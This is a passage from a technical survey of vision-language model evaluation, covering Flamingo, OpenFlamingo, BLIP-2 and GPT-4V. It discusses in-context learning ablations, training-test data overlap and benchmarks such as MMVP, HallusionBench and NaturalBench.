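In other respects, the protocol was more careful than CLIP's. The researchers used five of the 16 tests, including VQAv2 and OKVQA, to guide the model's design. They used separate portions of these five datasets for design decisions and final scores, but warned that the scores might still be too high. They did not use the other 11 tests, including VizWiz and Hateful Memes, until the design was finished.

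To limit overlap between training and test data, Flamingo's developers removed near copies of images in VQAv2, COCO and several other test sets from their image-text pairs. They did not filter the web pages, but a search of the 185 million images on those pages found 1,314 possible copies of test images, only 125 of them exact. They did not check for copies of VizWiz or Hateful Memes images, which they considered unlikely because the VizWiz photographs came from a mobile app and researchers had made the memes themselves.

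### Open reproductions

DeepMind did not release Flamingo's weights, so other researchers built their own versions. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, followed the same design with public training data and models of 3 to 9 billion weights. On seven datasets, these models reached 80–89% of the performance of the corresponding Flamingo models. That average hides a difference in how much they gained from examples:

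| Test | Model (9 billion weights) | 0 examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Flamingo | 51.8 | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo | 52.7 | 54.8 | 53.3 |
| VizWiz | Flamingo | 28.8 | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| VizWiz | OpenFlamingo | 27.5 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| Hateful Memes | Flamingo | 57.0 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| Hateful Memes | OpenFlamingo | 51.6 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

Examples in the prompt helped OpenFlamingo as much as the original Flamingo on VizWiz but hardly at all on VQAv2, and it stayed close to chance on Hateful Memes. Gao and colleagues suspect the training data, because its web documents had a median of only two pictures, often separated by long paragraphs, which gave the model little practice with long series of pictures. Flamingo's design alone evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn from its prompt.

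The largest OpenFlamingo model made some familiar errors. It answered 70.6% of VQAv2's yes/no questions correctly but only 30.5% of those with numerical answers. It also lost marks by giving long answers when the reference answers were only a word or two.

IDEFICS, another open reproduction, has versions with 9 and 80 billion parameters and was trained on a different collection of web pages. Researchers studying what such models learn from a prompt have usually used the smaller IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo.

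### What the examples teach

An example could teach a model the format of the answers, the range of likely answers, or how to work out an answer from a picture. Researchers can separate these effects by corrupting one part of each example and measuring how much the score falls.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, did this with OpenFlamingo and found similar results with IDEFICS. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, ran related tests on the smaller IDEFICS model with 16 examples. The table combines both papers' VQA results.

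| Change to the prompt | OpenFlamingo | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the examples' pictures | Almost no loss | 1.2–1.5 points lost |
| Give each example a different answer to the same question | Small loss | – |
| Remove the examples' questions | – | 3.5 points lost |
| Replace the examples' questions with random ones | Large loss | 9.5 points lost |
| Replace the examples' answers with random words | Score near zero | – |
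| Remove the picture the final question is about | Up to half the score lost | – |

The second row shows that changing an example's answer does little harm if the new answer is of the same kind. If an example asks "How many books are there?" about a picture of three books, the answer "5" is wrong but still shows that the answer should be a number. Replacing the answer with random words removes that clue too, and the model's answers become useless. *Towards Multimodal In-Context Learning for Vision & Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that models can benefit from examples with unrelated questions about other images.

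The last row shows that these models use the picture they are asked about. But they kept at least half of their score without it, which is about what we would expect from a strong language prior.

Chen and colleagues trace the weak effect of example pictures to Flamingo's design, in which text can draw directly on only the latest picture. When they hid the example pictures, the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt was still about 90% similar to its state with the pictures visible. But they saw a similar pattern in Qwen-VL, which lacks this restriction, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

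Another reason may be that example pictures teach a model little in VQA, since the question already specifies what to look for. Baldassini and colleagues found that the pictures mattered much more in tasks without a question. In object classification, removing or shuffling the example pictures lowered accuracy to about the level without examples. In captioning, text-only examples raised the score by 31 points, and adding the pictures raised it by another 20. With mismatched pictures, the model defaulted to the most common phrases in the example captions. Correct pairs may simply show the model that the text should describe the picture, which is already obvious when there is a question.

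Alayrac and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in the first version of their paper. They noted that gains levelled off quickly beyond 32 examples, and suggested that a few may be enough for a model to recognise a task it has already learned, while further examples do little to refine its performance.

### Voting and copying

Examples help more if they resemble the new question. RICES (Retrieval-based In-Context Example Selection) searches a labelled collection for the pictures most similar to the new one and puts those examples in the prompt. With 32 examples chosen this way, OpenFlamingo's score on Hateful Memes rose from 53.8 to 73.6.

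This is "few-shot" only in a loose sense, because the program chose the 32 examples in the prompt from the dataset's whole training set. It is also unclear how much of the model's accuracy comes from the search. If the most similar memes are mostly hateful, a model can do well by repeating the most common label in the prompt.

Baldassini and colleagues tested this by comparing IDEFICS with a simple vote over the same retrieved examples:

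score of an answer = sum of exp(similarity) over the examples with that answer

If two examples labelled "beagle" have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and one labelled "terrier" has 0.9, then "beagle" gets exp(0.8) + exp(0.7), or about 4.24, and "terrier" gets exp(0.9), or about 2.46, so "beagle" wins the vote. In classification, this vote did about as well as the nine-billion-weight model. On ImageNet, the largest Flamingo model scored slightly below its own image encoder, which reached 77.9% with no examples. Flamingo reached 77.3%, even with examples retrieved from a pool of 5,000 and results averaged over several orderings of the examples.

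Voting does not explain the results for VQA and captions, where the model did better than the vote. But the answers in the prompt still had a strong influence. When the researchers used the correct answer to choose examples with similar answers, scores rose well above those from ordinary retrieval.

The order of the examples also matters. RICES normally puts the most similar example last. With this order, IDEFICS repeated the last example's answer word for word 12% of the time in VQA, not counting "yes" and "no". Some of these copies must have been correct, since similar pictures often come with similar questions. But when the researchers reversed the order, the model still tended to copy the later examples, which were now the least similar. With randomly chosen examples, exact copies were extremely rare.

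Copying can also introduce details that aren't in the picture. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a photograph shows a white dog fetching a yellow toy. The retrieved examples included captions about a yellow dog in a leafy yard and a tan dog with a green squeaky toy. OpenFlamingo combined them into a caption about a yellow dog in a leafy yard holding a green squeaky toy. With random examples, it described a yellow Labrador running with a ball, which was closer to the photograph.

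### Tasks that only the examples define

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that make sense without examples, such as VQA and captioning, from tasks that don't, such as recognising objects by invented names. A higher score with examples on the first kind doesn't show that a model has learned from the example pictures, because it might only have picked up the format. To do well on the second kind, it has to learn the rule from the examples.

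Suppose a model is shown four beach photographs, two labelled "zop" because the dog is to the left of the woman and two labelled "wug" because it is to the right. The labels are made-up words and equally frequent, so they don't help the model label a fifth photograph by themselves. If it labels many such photographs correctly, it must have compared the example pictures.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, tested models of several sizes on a range of new tasks. They found that pictures mattered more in some tasks than in others, and that models may follow patterns in the examples even when these patterns contradict what the models learned in training.

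*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also takes a favourable view of learning from examples, but says it is contested whether current models learn visually from them at all. It criticises an earlier study for using tasks that a model can learn from the text of the examples without using the pictures, such as swapping two answer labels or replying "I don't know". It adds that, on average, models learn less well from examples with pictures than from text alone.

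Newer models may even make less use of examples. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) compared seven models on three captioning tests and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a user asks, can make a model rely less on the examples in its prompt. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned, so Flamingo's gains from four or 32 examples are a poor guide to how much the same examples would help them. The paper also measured attention, which indicates what parts of the prompt a model draws on, and found a focus on text over pictures. This is only indirect evidence, since a model can attend to something without its answer depending on it.

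## BLIP-2: zero-shot answers on familiar image collections

Salesforce released BLIP-2 in 2023. Like Flamingo, it writes answers to questions about pictures, but it cost much less to train. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a zero-shot score of 65.0% on VQAv2, 8.7 points above the largest Flamingo model, which is more than six times as large.

BLIP-2's training on images used captions, not questions, so visual question answering (VQA) was a new task for it. But the training data included COCO and Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 photographs with detailed descriptions. The main VQA tests use images from the same two collections.

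### Thirty-two queries between two frozen models

BLIP-2 connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a smaller network called the Querying Transformer, or Q-Former. The Q-Former has 188 million weights, including 32 learned queries. Each query gathers information from the whole picture and returns a list of 768 numbers. CLIP's image encoder, one of two that the researchers tried, outputs 257 lists of 1,024 numbers per picture, so the Q-Former passes less than a tenth as many numbers to the language model.

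In zero-shot use, the Q-Former produces its 32 outputs without access to the question. If a user asks what a woman in a beach snapshot is throwing, the language model can answer from the picture only if those outputs already include information about the stick.

The Q-Former first trains without the language model, on three losses at once. They differ in how information can flow between the queries and the text:

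| Loss | What the Q-Former learns to do | Flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Give an image and its own text a higher similarity than wrong pairs | None between queries and text |
| Generation | Write the caption word by word | From queries to text only |
| Matching | Decide whether an image and a text belong together | Both ways |

The contrastive loss resembles CLIP's, but each image has 32 outputs, and the loss uses the one most similar to the text. In the generation loss, information about the image reaches the text only through the queries, so the queries have to extract whatever the caption mentions.

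The second stage adds the language model. One new layer converts the 32 outputs to the size of the language model's word embeddings and puts them in front of the text. The language model then generates the caption, or completes it from a given beginning. Training updates only the Q-Former and the new layer. Both stages together took less than nine days on one machine with 16 graphics processors.

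Li and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage, which is close to Flamingo's approach. Zero-shot VQA accuracy was much lower, and with OPT, one of the language models, it got drastically worse as training went on.

### A matching head instead of a cosine

CLIP encodes the picture and the caption separately and compares them only at the end, with a single cosine. BLIP-2's matching head processes them together, so the words of the caption can influence what the queries take from the picture. A small classifier then judges each query's output:

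matching score = average of the classifier's 32 outputs

The head also trains on harder wrong pairs. The more similar a wrong caption is to the picture by the contrastive measure, the more likely it is to be used in training. For the beach snapshot, "A man walks a dog on a beach" is more likely to be used than "Two men repair a bicycle". Because the head learns to classify each pair as a match or not, it can reject a caption that has no competitors, which CLIP's softmax cannot do.

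A model that reads an image and a caption together can use word order, but it may not. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a head that reads both for BLIP, BLIP-2's predecessor. BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for most COCO images when Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions.

The matching head is also slow because it has to run for every image-caption pair. Flickr30K's 1,000 test images and 5,000 captions make 5 million pairs. BLIP-2 therefore uses the plain similarity score to shortlist 128 candidates for each search, then reorders them with the matching head. This reduces the work to 768,000 pairs across image-to-text and text-to-image search.

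### How much depends on the language model

The table gives zero-shot scores for two Flamingo models and four of the six BLIP-2 versions. It covers VQAv2, OK-VQA (the test of outside knowledge) and GQA, whose computer-generated questions are about objects, their attributes and their positions.

| Model | Image encoder | Total weights | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT 6.7B | Larger | 7.8 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
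| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | Smaller | 3.4 billion | 62.3 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | Larger | 4.1 billion | 63.0 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | Larger | 12.1 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Smallest Flamingo | – | 3.2 billion | 49.2 | 41.2 | – |
| Largest Flamingo | – | 80 billion | 56.3 | 50.6 | – |

With the same image encoder, replacing OPT 6.7B with the smaller FlanT5-XL raised the VQAv2 score by 10.4 points. Using a larger image encoder raised it by only 0.7 points. FlanT5 was trained to follow written instructions, while OPT was trained only to continue text.

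The zero-shot gap between the OPT and FlanT5 versions probably has little to do with vision, since it closed after fine-tuning on VQAv2, when the OPT version scored 82.2% and the FlanT5-XL version 81.6%. Fine-tuning also brought larger pictures, a trainable image encoder and a Q-Former that receives the question, but both versions got these changes. OPT apparently had enough information about the pictures before fine-tuning but was bad at turning it into the expected answers.

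An experiment without any joint training supports the same conclusion. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a captioning model to write 100 captions per picture, focusing on the parts relevant to the question, and gave them to text-only language models. On VQAv2's validation questions, UnifiedQAv2, a model trained to answer questions about text, scored 62.1% with the captions and 33.4% without them. GPT-J, a general language model twice its size, scored 28.7% with the same captions.

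The largest version of that system scored 64.8% on the VQAv2 test, where BLIP-2 scored 65.0%. The BLIP-2 paper leaves it out of its comparison table, although three of the paper's four authors, including Junnan Li, had worked on it. BLIP-2 did better on OK-VQA, by 45.9% to 35.9%, and doesn't need 100 captions per question. But on the everyday questions in VQAv2, giving good written descriptions of the image to a good text model worked about as well.

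### Why Flamingo stayed ahead on OK-VQA

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) designed *OK-VQA* around questions that a picture alone can't answer, such as which American president is associated with a stuffed animal (a teddy bear). They also removed questions whose answers were too common, which makes guessing less effective.

Li and colleagues suspect that Flamingo scored higher on OK-VQA because its 70-billion-parameter language model holds more knowledge than the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5-XXL in BLIP-2. BLIP-2's own results fit this explanation, since going from the 2.7-billion to the 6.7-billion version of OPT added 4.7 points on OK-VQA but only 0.3 on VQAv2.

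Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The smallest Flamingo, with 3.2 billion weights in total, scored 41.2% on OK-VQA, slightly more than BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL. Tiong and colleagues had suggested that training on an enormous set of pictures and text helps Flamingo connect images with knowledge, which would benefit even a small model. Flamingo's prompts also included two solved text examples from the dataset, while BLIP-2's included none. However, BLIP-2's developers asked FlanT5 for a "short answer" and adjusted the answer search to favour brevity, because short answers match the human answers better.

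BLIP-2's GQA score of 44.7% is only 2.6 points above the 42.1% that Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, report for a model trained on the dataset's questions without the pictures. People reached 89.3%. The model without pictures had learned the dataset's usual answers, however, and BLIP-2 had not. UnifiedQAv2 is a fairer comparison. It scored 25.9% without captions or GQA training, so BLIP-2 was certainly using the pictures, though not very well.

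### Which pictures BLIP-2 had seen

Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on the same 129 million images as BLIP. According to the BLIP paper, these include 113,000 from COCO. VQAv2 uses COCO's original split of about 83,000 training, 41,000 validation and 81,000 test images, so at least 30,000 of the COCO images used to train BLIP-2 must have come from the validation or test sets.

The COCO training pairs probably came from the "Karpathy" split, a common rearrangement of COCO that moves about 30,000 validation images into training and holds back the other 10,000. Salesforce's *Dataset Zoo* lists 566,747 pairs in its COCO caption training set, which matches the BLIP paper, and Salesforce's *Example on Finetuning BLIP on COCO-Captioning* loads that set from a file for the Karpathy split. According to *Vision Language Transformers* (2023), a survey, developers leave some images out to avoid leakage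 into later tests. This protects captioning and retrieval tests that use the same split, but not VQA tests that use COCO's original one.

| Test | Source of its images | Were they in BLIP-2's training data? |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, test-dev (65.0%) | COCO test images | Not through COCO's captions; some may have entered another way |
| VQAv2, validation (65.2%) | COCO validation images | Very probably about three quarters |
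| OK-VQA (45.9%) | COCO validation images | Probably about three quarters, if its test images are a typical sample |
| GQA, test-dev (44.7%) | Visual Genome's collection, with additions for testing | Unclear |

The main VQAv2 result therefore rests on pictures that BLIP-2 mostly hadn't seen, though some could have entered its training data in two other ways, one of which is through the web images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.59% of COCO's evaluation images in LAION-400M. BLIP-2 used 115 million images from that collection, so the percentage in its training data may be lower, but the search was conservative and may have missed some copies.

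The other is Visual Genome, which supplied 100,000 training images. *Vision Language Transformers* describes all of Visual Genome's images as belonging to COCO, whereas *X-LXMERT* (2020) reports only 51,000 shared images. Both could be right if the rest come from COCO's test or unlabelled images, and BLIP-2 may then have trained on some VQAv2 test images.

The overlap is harder to determine for GQA, because Hudson and Manning added 5,000 specially annotated images for its test set. Researchers already knew that overlap could be a problem. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) reports that the training data of an earlier model, LXMERT, contained items from GQA's validation set. The study removed these items before testing. In *LXMERT* (2019), Tan and Bansal had excluded all COCO test images.

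### What familiar pictures are worth

Captions can reveal answers even to someone who cannot see the picture, as Agrawal and colleagues had found. When Tiong and colleagues gave UnifiedQAv2 the five human captions that COCO provides for each picture, its score rose from 33.4% to 56.9% on VQAv2 and from 10.3% to 28.1% on OK-VQA. BLIP-2 probably had little chance to memorise such captions. With the larger image encoder, it processed about 420 million examples in the first stage and about 120 million in the second, so it used each of the 129 million images about four times if training sampled them evenly.

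BLIP-2 had probably seen most of the VQAv2 validation pictures and few of the test ones, so its scores on the two sets give a rough check on whether familiarity helped. The scores are almost the same, at 65.2% on validation and 65.0% on test, but the test questions may be easier. Plug-and-Play VQA and an earlier system called VLKD both scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher on the test questions than on the validation questions, while all six versions of BLIP-2 scored slightly lower. Familiar pictures may therefore have added a point or two to the best version's validation score. Plug-and-Play VQA is an imperfect comparison because it builds on BLIP. Tiong and colleagues kept the validation pictures out of its final training on captions to prevent a leak, but BLIP's earlier training had probably included them.

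Removing an advantage of that size would not overturn BLIP-2's lead over Flamingo on VQAv2, and BLIP-2 lost on OK-VQA even with it. The scores don't measure how well BLIP-2 handles a different kind of picture, because even the unseen COCO test images came from the same source as the training ones, Flickr. COCO also influenced the text that BLIP-2 learned from web images. BLIP's captioning model, fine-tuned on COCO, wrote ten captions for each web image, and training used the two that fitted best out of these and the original.

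### Retrieval after practice on COCO

"Zero-shot" has almost the opposite meaning in BLIP-2's image-text retrieval results, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model's image encoder and Q-Former on COCO before testing it on Flickr30K. The fine-tuning used the same three losses as the first stage. On Flickr30K, BLIP-2 ranked a correct caption first for 97.6% of images and the correct image first for 89.7% of captions, compared with 88.0% and 68.7% for CLIP.

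In VQA, the task was new to BLIP-2 but the kind of image was familiar. For retrieval, the model had already been trained on the task with COCO, and only the Flickr30K dataset was new. COCO is close to ideal training data for Flickr30K, since both consist of Flickr photographs with five captions each. CLIP had no such training, which must account for part of BLIP-2's lead. The matching head probably helped as well, but the comparison can't separate the two effects. By 2025, SigLIP 2 had come within 4 points of both retrieval scores just by comparing embeddings.

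Copies of the test images in the training data matter much less here. Ramos and colleagues found 1.81% of Flickr30K's images in LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on LAION's data ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of images with identical copies in that data and 36.0% of the rest. Because so few images have copies, this 9.6-point gap would add less than 0.2 points to the overall score.

### No gain from solved examples

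Li and colleagues also put solved VQA examples in the prompt, as Flamingo's developers had, and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the training data, in which each example had only one picture and one text, so BLIP-2 did not learn to relate several pairs to each other. Flamingo learned to do this from training on whole web pages.

This explanation is plausible, but there may be another for the FlanT5 versions. Much of what similar models gain from examples in VQA is the answer format, which the prompt and the preference for short answers already provided. Whatever the cause, a user with an unusual task couldn't improve BLIP-2's answers by showing it a few examples, and would have had to fine-tune it.

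### Generated pictures and black ones

*Generative Visual Question Answering* (2023) tested BLIP-2 and six other models on computer-generated images. BLIP-2 scored highest, at 55.74%, but this was well below its 82.30% on VQAv2. Its answers were also the second least stable of the seven, with a "flip rate" of 23.80%.

The drop of 27 points is hard to interpret. The VQAv2 figure matches the best fine-tuned score that Li and colleagues report, so it can't be the zero-shot model's score. If the researchers copied it from the BLIP-2 paper and ran a different version on the generated images, much of the drop could come from the lack of fine-tuning. The models also ranked similarly on the original photographs and the generated images, which suggests that the questions account for some of the difficulty.

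*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) reports that BLIP-2 scored 1.46% on VQAv2 and 2.93% on OK-VQA when every image was completely black, while GPT-3, given only the questions, scored 35.88% and 23.95%. The paper treats these scores as signs of leaked test data. A language prior is enough to explain GPT-3's scores, since Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored even higher on VQAv2.

BLIP-2's score is strange for the opposite reason, because it is far lower than the score of a system that always gives the most common answer. BLIP-2 may have answered as if the black image were the scene in question, or in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Either way, a low score on black images doesn't show that BLIP-2 doesn't rely on its language prior when given a real photograph.

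### After the Q-Former

Most later models kept BLIP-2's general plan. *From Pixels to Prompts* lists the usual parts of a modern vision-language model as an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The connector often became simpler. LLaVA, also from 2023, uses a small network that passes on the features of every image patch instead of condensing them into 32 outputs as BLIP-2 does.

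LLaVA's developers also trained it on instructions and answers about pictures, so answering questions about images was not a new task for it. *MindVLM* (2026), a paper on image captioning, found that LLaVA-1.5's instruction-training data also included 232 of the paper's 1,000 COCO test images. The two systems it compared scored lower on those images than on the rest. This is some reassurance about memorisation, but the lower scores may also reflect LLaVA's training set, which favoured crowded scenes that are harder to describe.

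## GPT-4V and its successors on visual questions

In September 2023, OpenAI added GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to ChatGPT. Outside researchers could send it questions but couldn't inspect its training data. They found that it named objects well, even in paintings and sketches, but did far worse than people on simple questions about visual details. By 2026, newer models had closed much of the gap on some of the older tests. But on a test from October 2026, the best of nine models failed to notice 30% of the parts that researchers had removed from familiar objects.

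### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). The model first learned to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and licensed sources. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answers human trainers prefer. The card deals mainly with safety and names none of the datasets. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) refers readers elsewhere for exam and academic test results.

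Outsiders can't establish which test images were new to GPT-4V. With BLIP-2, they could at least compare the lists of training and test datasets. For GPT-4V, "zero-shot" therefore means only that the prompt contained no solved examples. Only photographs taken after training ended are certain to be new, and COCO and Flickr30K had been on the web for years before that.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is slightly more specific about the next model's training data. It gives October 2023 as the end date for the data behind GPT-4o's text and voice abilities, and lists "industry-standard machine learning datasets" among the sources. This makes it more likely that the model had seen benchmark material, but does not show which benchmarks or whether their test portions were included.

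In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI is more open about the model's mistakes. Before the release, it worked with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people. The test group grew from about 200 to 16,000 users, one of whom reported that the model had very confidently described an item that wasn't on a menu. Experts found that the model sometimes missed text and mathematical symbols and failed to recognise where things were in a picture. OpenAI considered it unfit for any medical use.

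### Thirteen datasets under distribution shift

In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V on 13 datasets, each covering several domains, such as different artistic styles, hospitals or wildlife camera locations. Researchers normally train a model on some of a dataset's domains and test it on another. GPT-4V had no such training, so the study measured how well it coped with a wide range of images.

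OpenAI limited each account to 100 requests a day, and later to 500. The researchers therefore drew random samples covering all classes and domains, at first about 180 images from most datasets and later about 1,800. They also collected up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had got wrong.

The prompt turned classification into visual question answering. It contained the question "What is in this image?", the possible labels, and a request for an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and the reasoning. CLIP instead picked the label that best matched the image. The study used one of the smaller CLIP models, so the comparison understates what CLIP can do. The other two models were LLaVA-1.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision.

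The table gives accuracy in percent on the larger samples.

| Dataset | What the model has to name | Labels | CLIP | LLaVA | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 7 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| VLCS | Objects from four photograph collections | 5 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Office-Home | Everyday items in four styles | 65 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
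| DomainNet | Objects in six styles | 345 | 58.2 | 37.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Fmow | Land use in satellite images | 62 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Animals in wildlife-camera images | 10 | 21.4 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| iWildCam | Animals in wildlife-camera images | 323 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in lymph-node tissue | 2 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| HAM10000 | Skin diseases | 7 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 34.1 | 33.5 |
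| NIH-Chest | Lung diseases in X-rays | 15 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| COVID | Types of pneumonia | 3 | 49.0 | 42.0 | 31.3 | 51.5 |
| DrugOOD, by assay | Active or inactive molecules | 2 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| DrugOOD, by scaffold | Active or inactive molecules | 2 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 50.8 |

The table lists GPT-4V's accuracy on VLCS as 80.9%. Han and colleagues report 88.8%, but they count 1,455 correct answers out of 1,799, which is 80.9%. The lower figure is probably right, because GPT-4V scored 79.7% on the smaller sample. The correction lowers its average on the five datasets of DomainBed, a standard benchmark for such shifts, from 77.7% to 76.1%. The best method in the comparison that had trained on DomainBed's own data averaged 68.9%. On TerraIncognita, however, one of those methods reached 52.9%, 7 points more than GPT-4V.

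GPT-4V beat CLIP by 20 to 25 points on the two sets of wildlife-camera images, its largest lead, and by about 10 points on Office-Home and DomainNet. On the medical and molecular tasks, its lead was small or absent except on skin diseases, where it beat chance but was still wrong about two times in three. It was close to chance on tumours and slightly below chance on pneumonia.

GPT-4V's answers on the molecule test depended partly on the prompt. The researchers first asked what was in the image and offered only "active" and "inactive" as choices. In one case, GPT-4V's response was that a chemical structure isn't active in the sense of physical motion. The researchers then told it to act as a chemistry expert and judge the molecule's reactivity, and accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.5%. They call this a notable improvement, but with about 1,250 answers, a one-point change could easily be luck.

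GPT-4V also failed to return a usable answer to many requests, and the accuracy figures exclude these. On NIH-Chest, it answered only 535 of 1,800 requests. The researchers give usage limits, network faults and images the model couldn't handle as possible causes. Counting every missing answer as wrong would lower its score there from 8.4% to 2.5%. On Office-Home, where Gemini answered fewer questions, it would reverse the order of the two models and put GPT-4V ahead by 88.8% to 84.9%. Network faults don't reflect a model's ability to interpret images, but a refusal matters to a user as much as a wrong answer does.

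GPT-4V correctly classified 77.4% of the Office-Home images and 52.3% of the DomainNet images that CLIP had got wrong, so it avoided many of CLIP's mistakes. It also scored 100% on the tumour and molecule images that CLIP had got wrong, despite being near chance on random samples of both. The most likely explanation is that each model kept giving one label. If CLIP calls every molecule active, all its mistakes are on inactive molecules, and a model that always answers "inactive" gets them all right.

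GPT-4V was tested on pictures from PACS, VLCS and Office-Home that had been altered so that it couldn't have seen them before. Adding random noise lowered its accuracy on Office-Home only from 88.9% to 87.4%. It was also tested on new pictures made in other styles with the image generator ControlNet. GPT-4V scored 75.5% on the Office-Home version, compared with 79.4% for Gemini, 72.2% for CLIP and 61.8% for LLaVA. On the PACS version, all four scored about 99%.

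Han and colleagues suggest that such high scores may mean the pictures were in the models' training data, but that can't be true of pictures they had just generated. Telling a dog from a guitar among seven options is easy for these models. Because accuracy also depends on how hard the task is, low accuracy on tissue slides doesn't show that the slides were missing from the training data.

Finally, the researchers tried in-context examples on four of the datasets where GPT-4V had done badly. For Camelyon17, the prompt contained a labelled normal slide and a labelled tumour slide from one hospital, followed by an unlabelled slide from another. Accuracy improved by 3.7% on Camelyon17, 8.4% on COVID, 2.4% on the DrugOOD assay data and 16.67% on NIH-Chest. The researchers used only two randomly chosen examples per dataset, so other examples might have helped more or less. It also isn't clear how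 much the example pictures contributed. In similar experiments with OpenFlamingo, they contributed very little.

### Pictures that CLIP can't tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* introduced MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a test that requires more attention to detail than naming the main object in a picture. The researchers searched ImageNet and LAION for pairs of pictures with nearly identical CLIP embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text (cosine similarity below 0.6). They found the visible difference in each pair by hand and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

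MMVP has 150 pairs of pictures and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options earns 25%. According to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), GPT-4V scored 38.7%, and every other model except Gemini scored below 25%.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, but the models' scores count pairs of questions. If the volunteers' mistakes were independent, they would have got about 92% of the pairs right, still more than 50 points ahead of GPT-4V. GPT-4V trailed by this much even though it may well have seen some of the pictures in training, since they came from public collections.

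The researchers blame CLIP's encoder, which many vision-language models use. They sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's scores on each kind with other models' scores. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. CLIP's weaknesses therefore explain LLaVA's errors much better than GPT-4V's. Even for LLaVA-1.5, adding DINOv2's features raised the score from 24.7% to at most 31.3%.

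### Edited pictures, missing pictures and opposite answers

A model can also go wrong by relying on its general knowledge instead of the picture. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 165 original images, 181 human-edited versions and 1,129 yes/no questions. A model may be able to answer some of the questions, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, without a map. The researchers asked such questions with no image, with the original image and with an edited one. If an edited chart contradicts the model's general knowledge, the correct answer is the one in the chart.

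Question-pair accuracy, the strictest of the main scores, gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly in every version. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time with two versions and 12.5% with three. GPT-4V scored 31.42%, and the other 14 models all scored below 16%, about what guessing would achieve.

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses ordinary photographs instead of edited ones. Its makers looked for pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched with the wrong captions, many of them from Flickr30K. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and people checked the answers against the photographs. Each item combines two photographs with two questions, so that the answers alternate:

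| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | Yes | No |
| Question B | No | Yes |

A model solves an item only if it gets all four answers right. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the answers right but solves no items, and random guessing solves 1 in 16. People solved more than 90% of the items, while GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o scored more than 50 percentage points lower. GPT-4o struggled, for example, to tell whether two people were looking in the same direction.

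NaturalBench also showed why the alternation matters. GPT-3.5, which receives no images, was trained on half of the questions and answers from each of six older benchmarks. On the other half it did far better than chance, and sometimes as well as a LLaVA model that had trained with the images, but on NaturalBench it stayed at chance. Benchmarks with questions that can be answered without the images are still in use, as Asadi and colleagues found in 2026 when they removed the images from six of them.

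### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked models questions whose wording contains no hints, but whose usual answer is wrong for the picture. They altered one feature of something familiar, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. Their test, VLMBias, also covers flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids with one odd cell.

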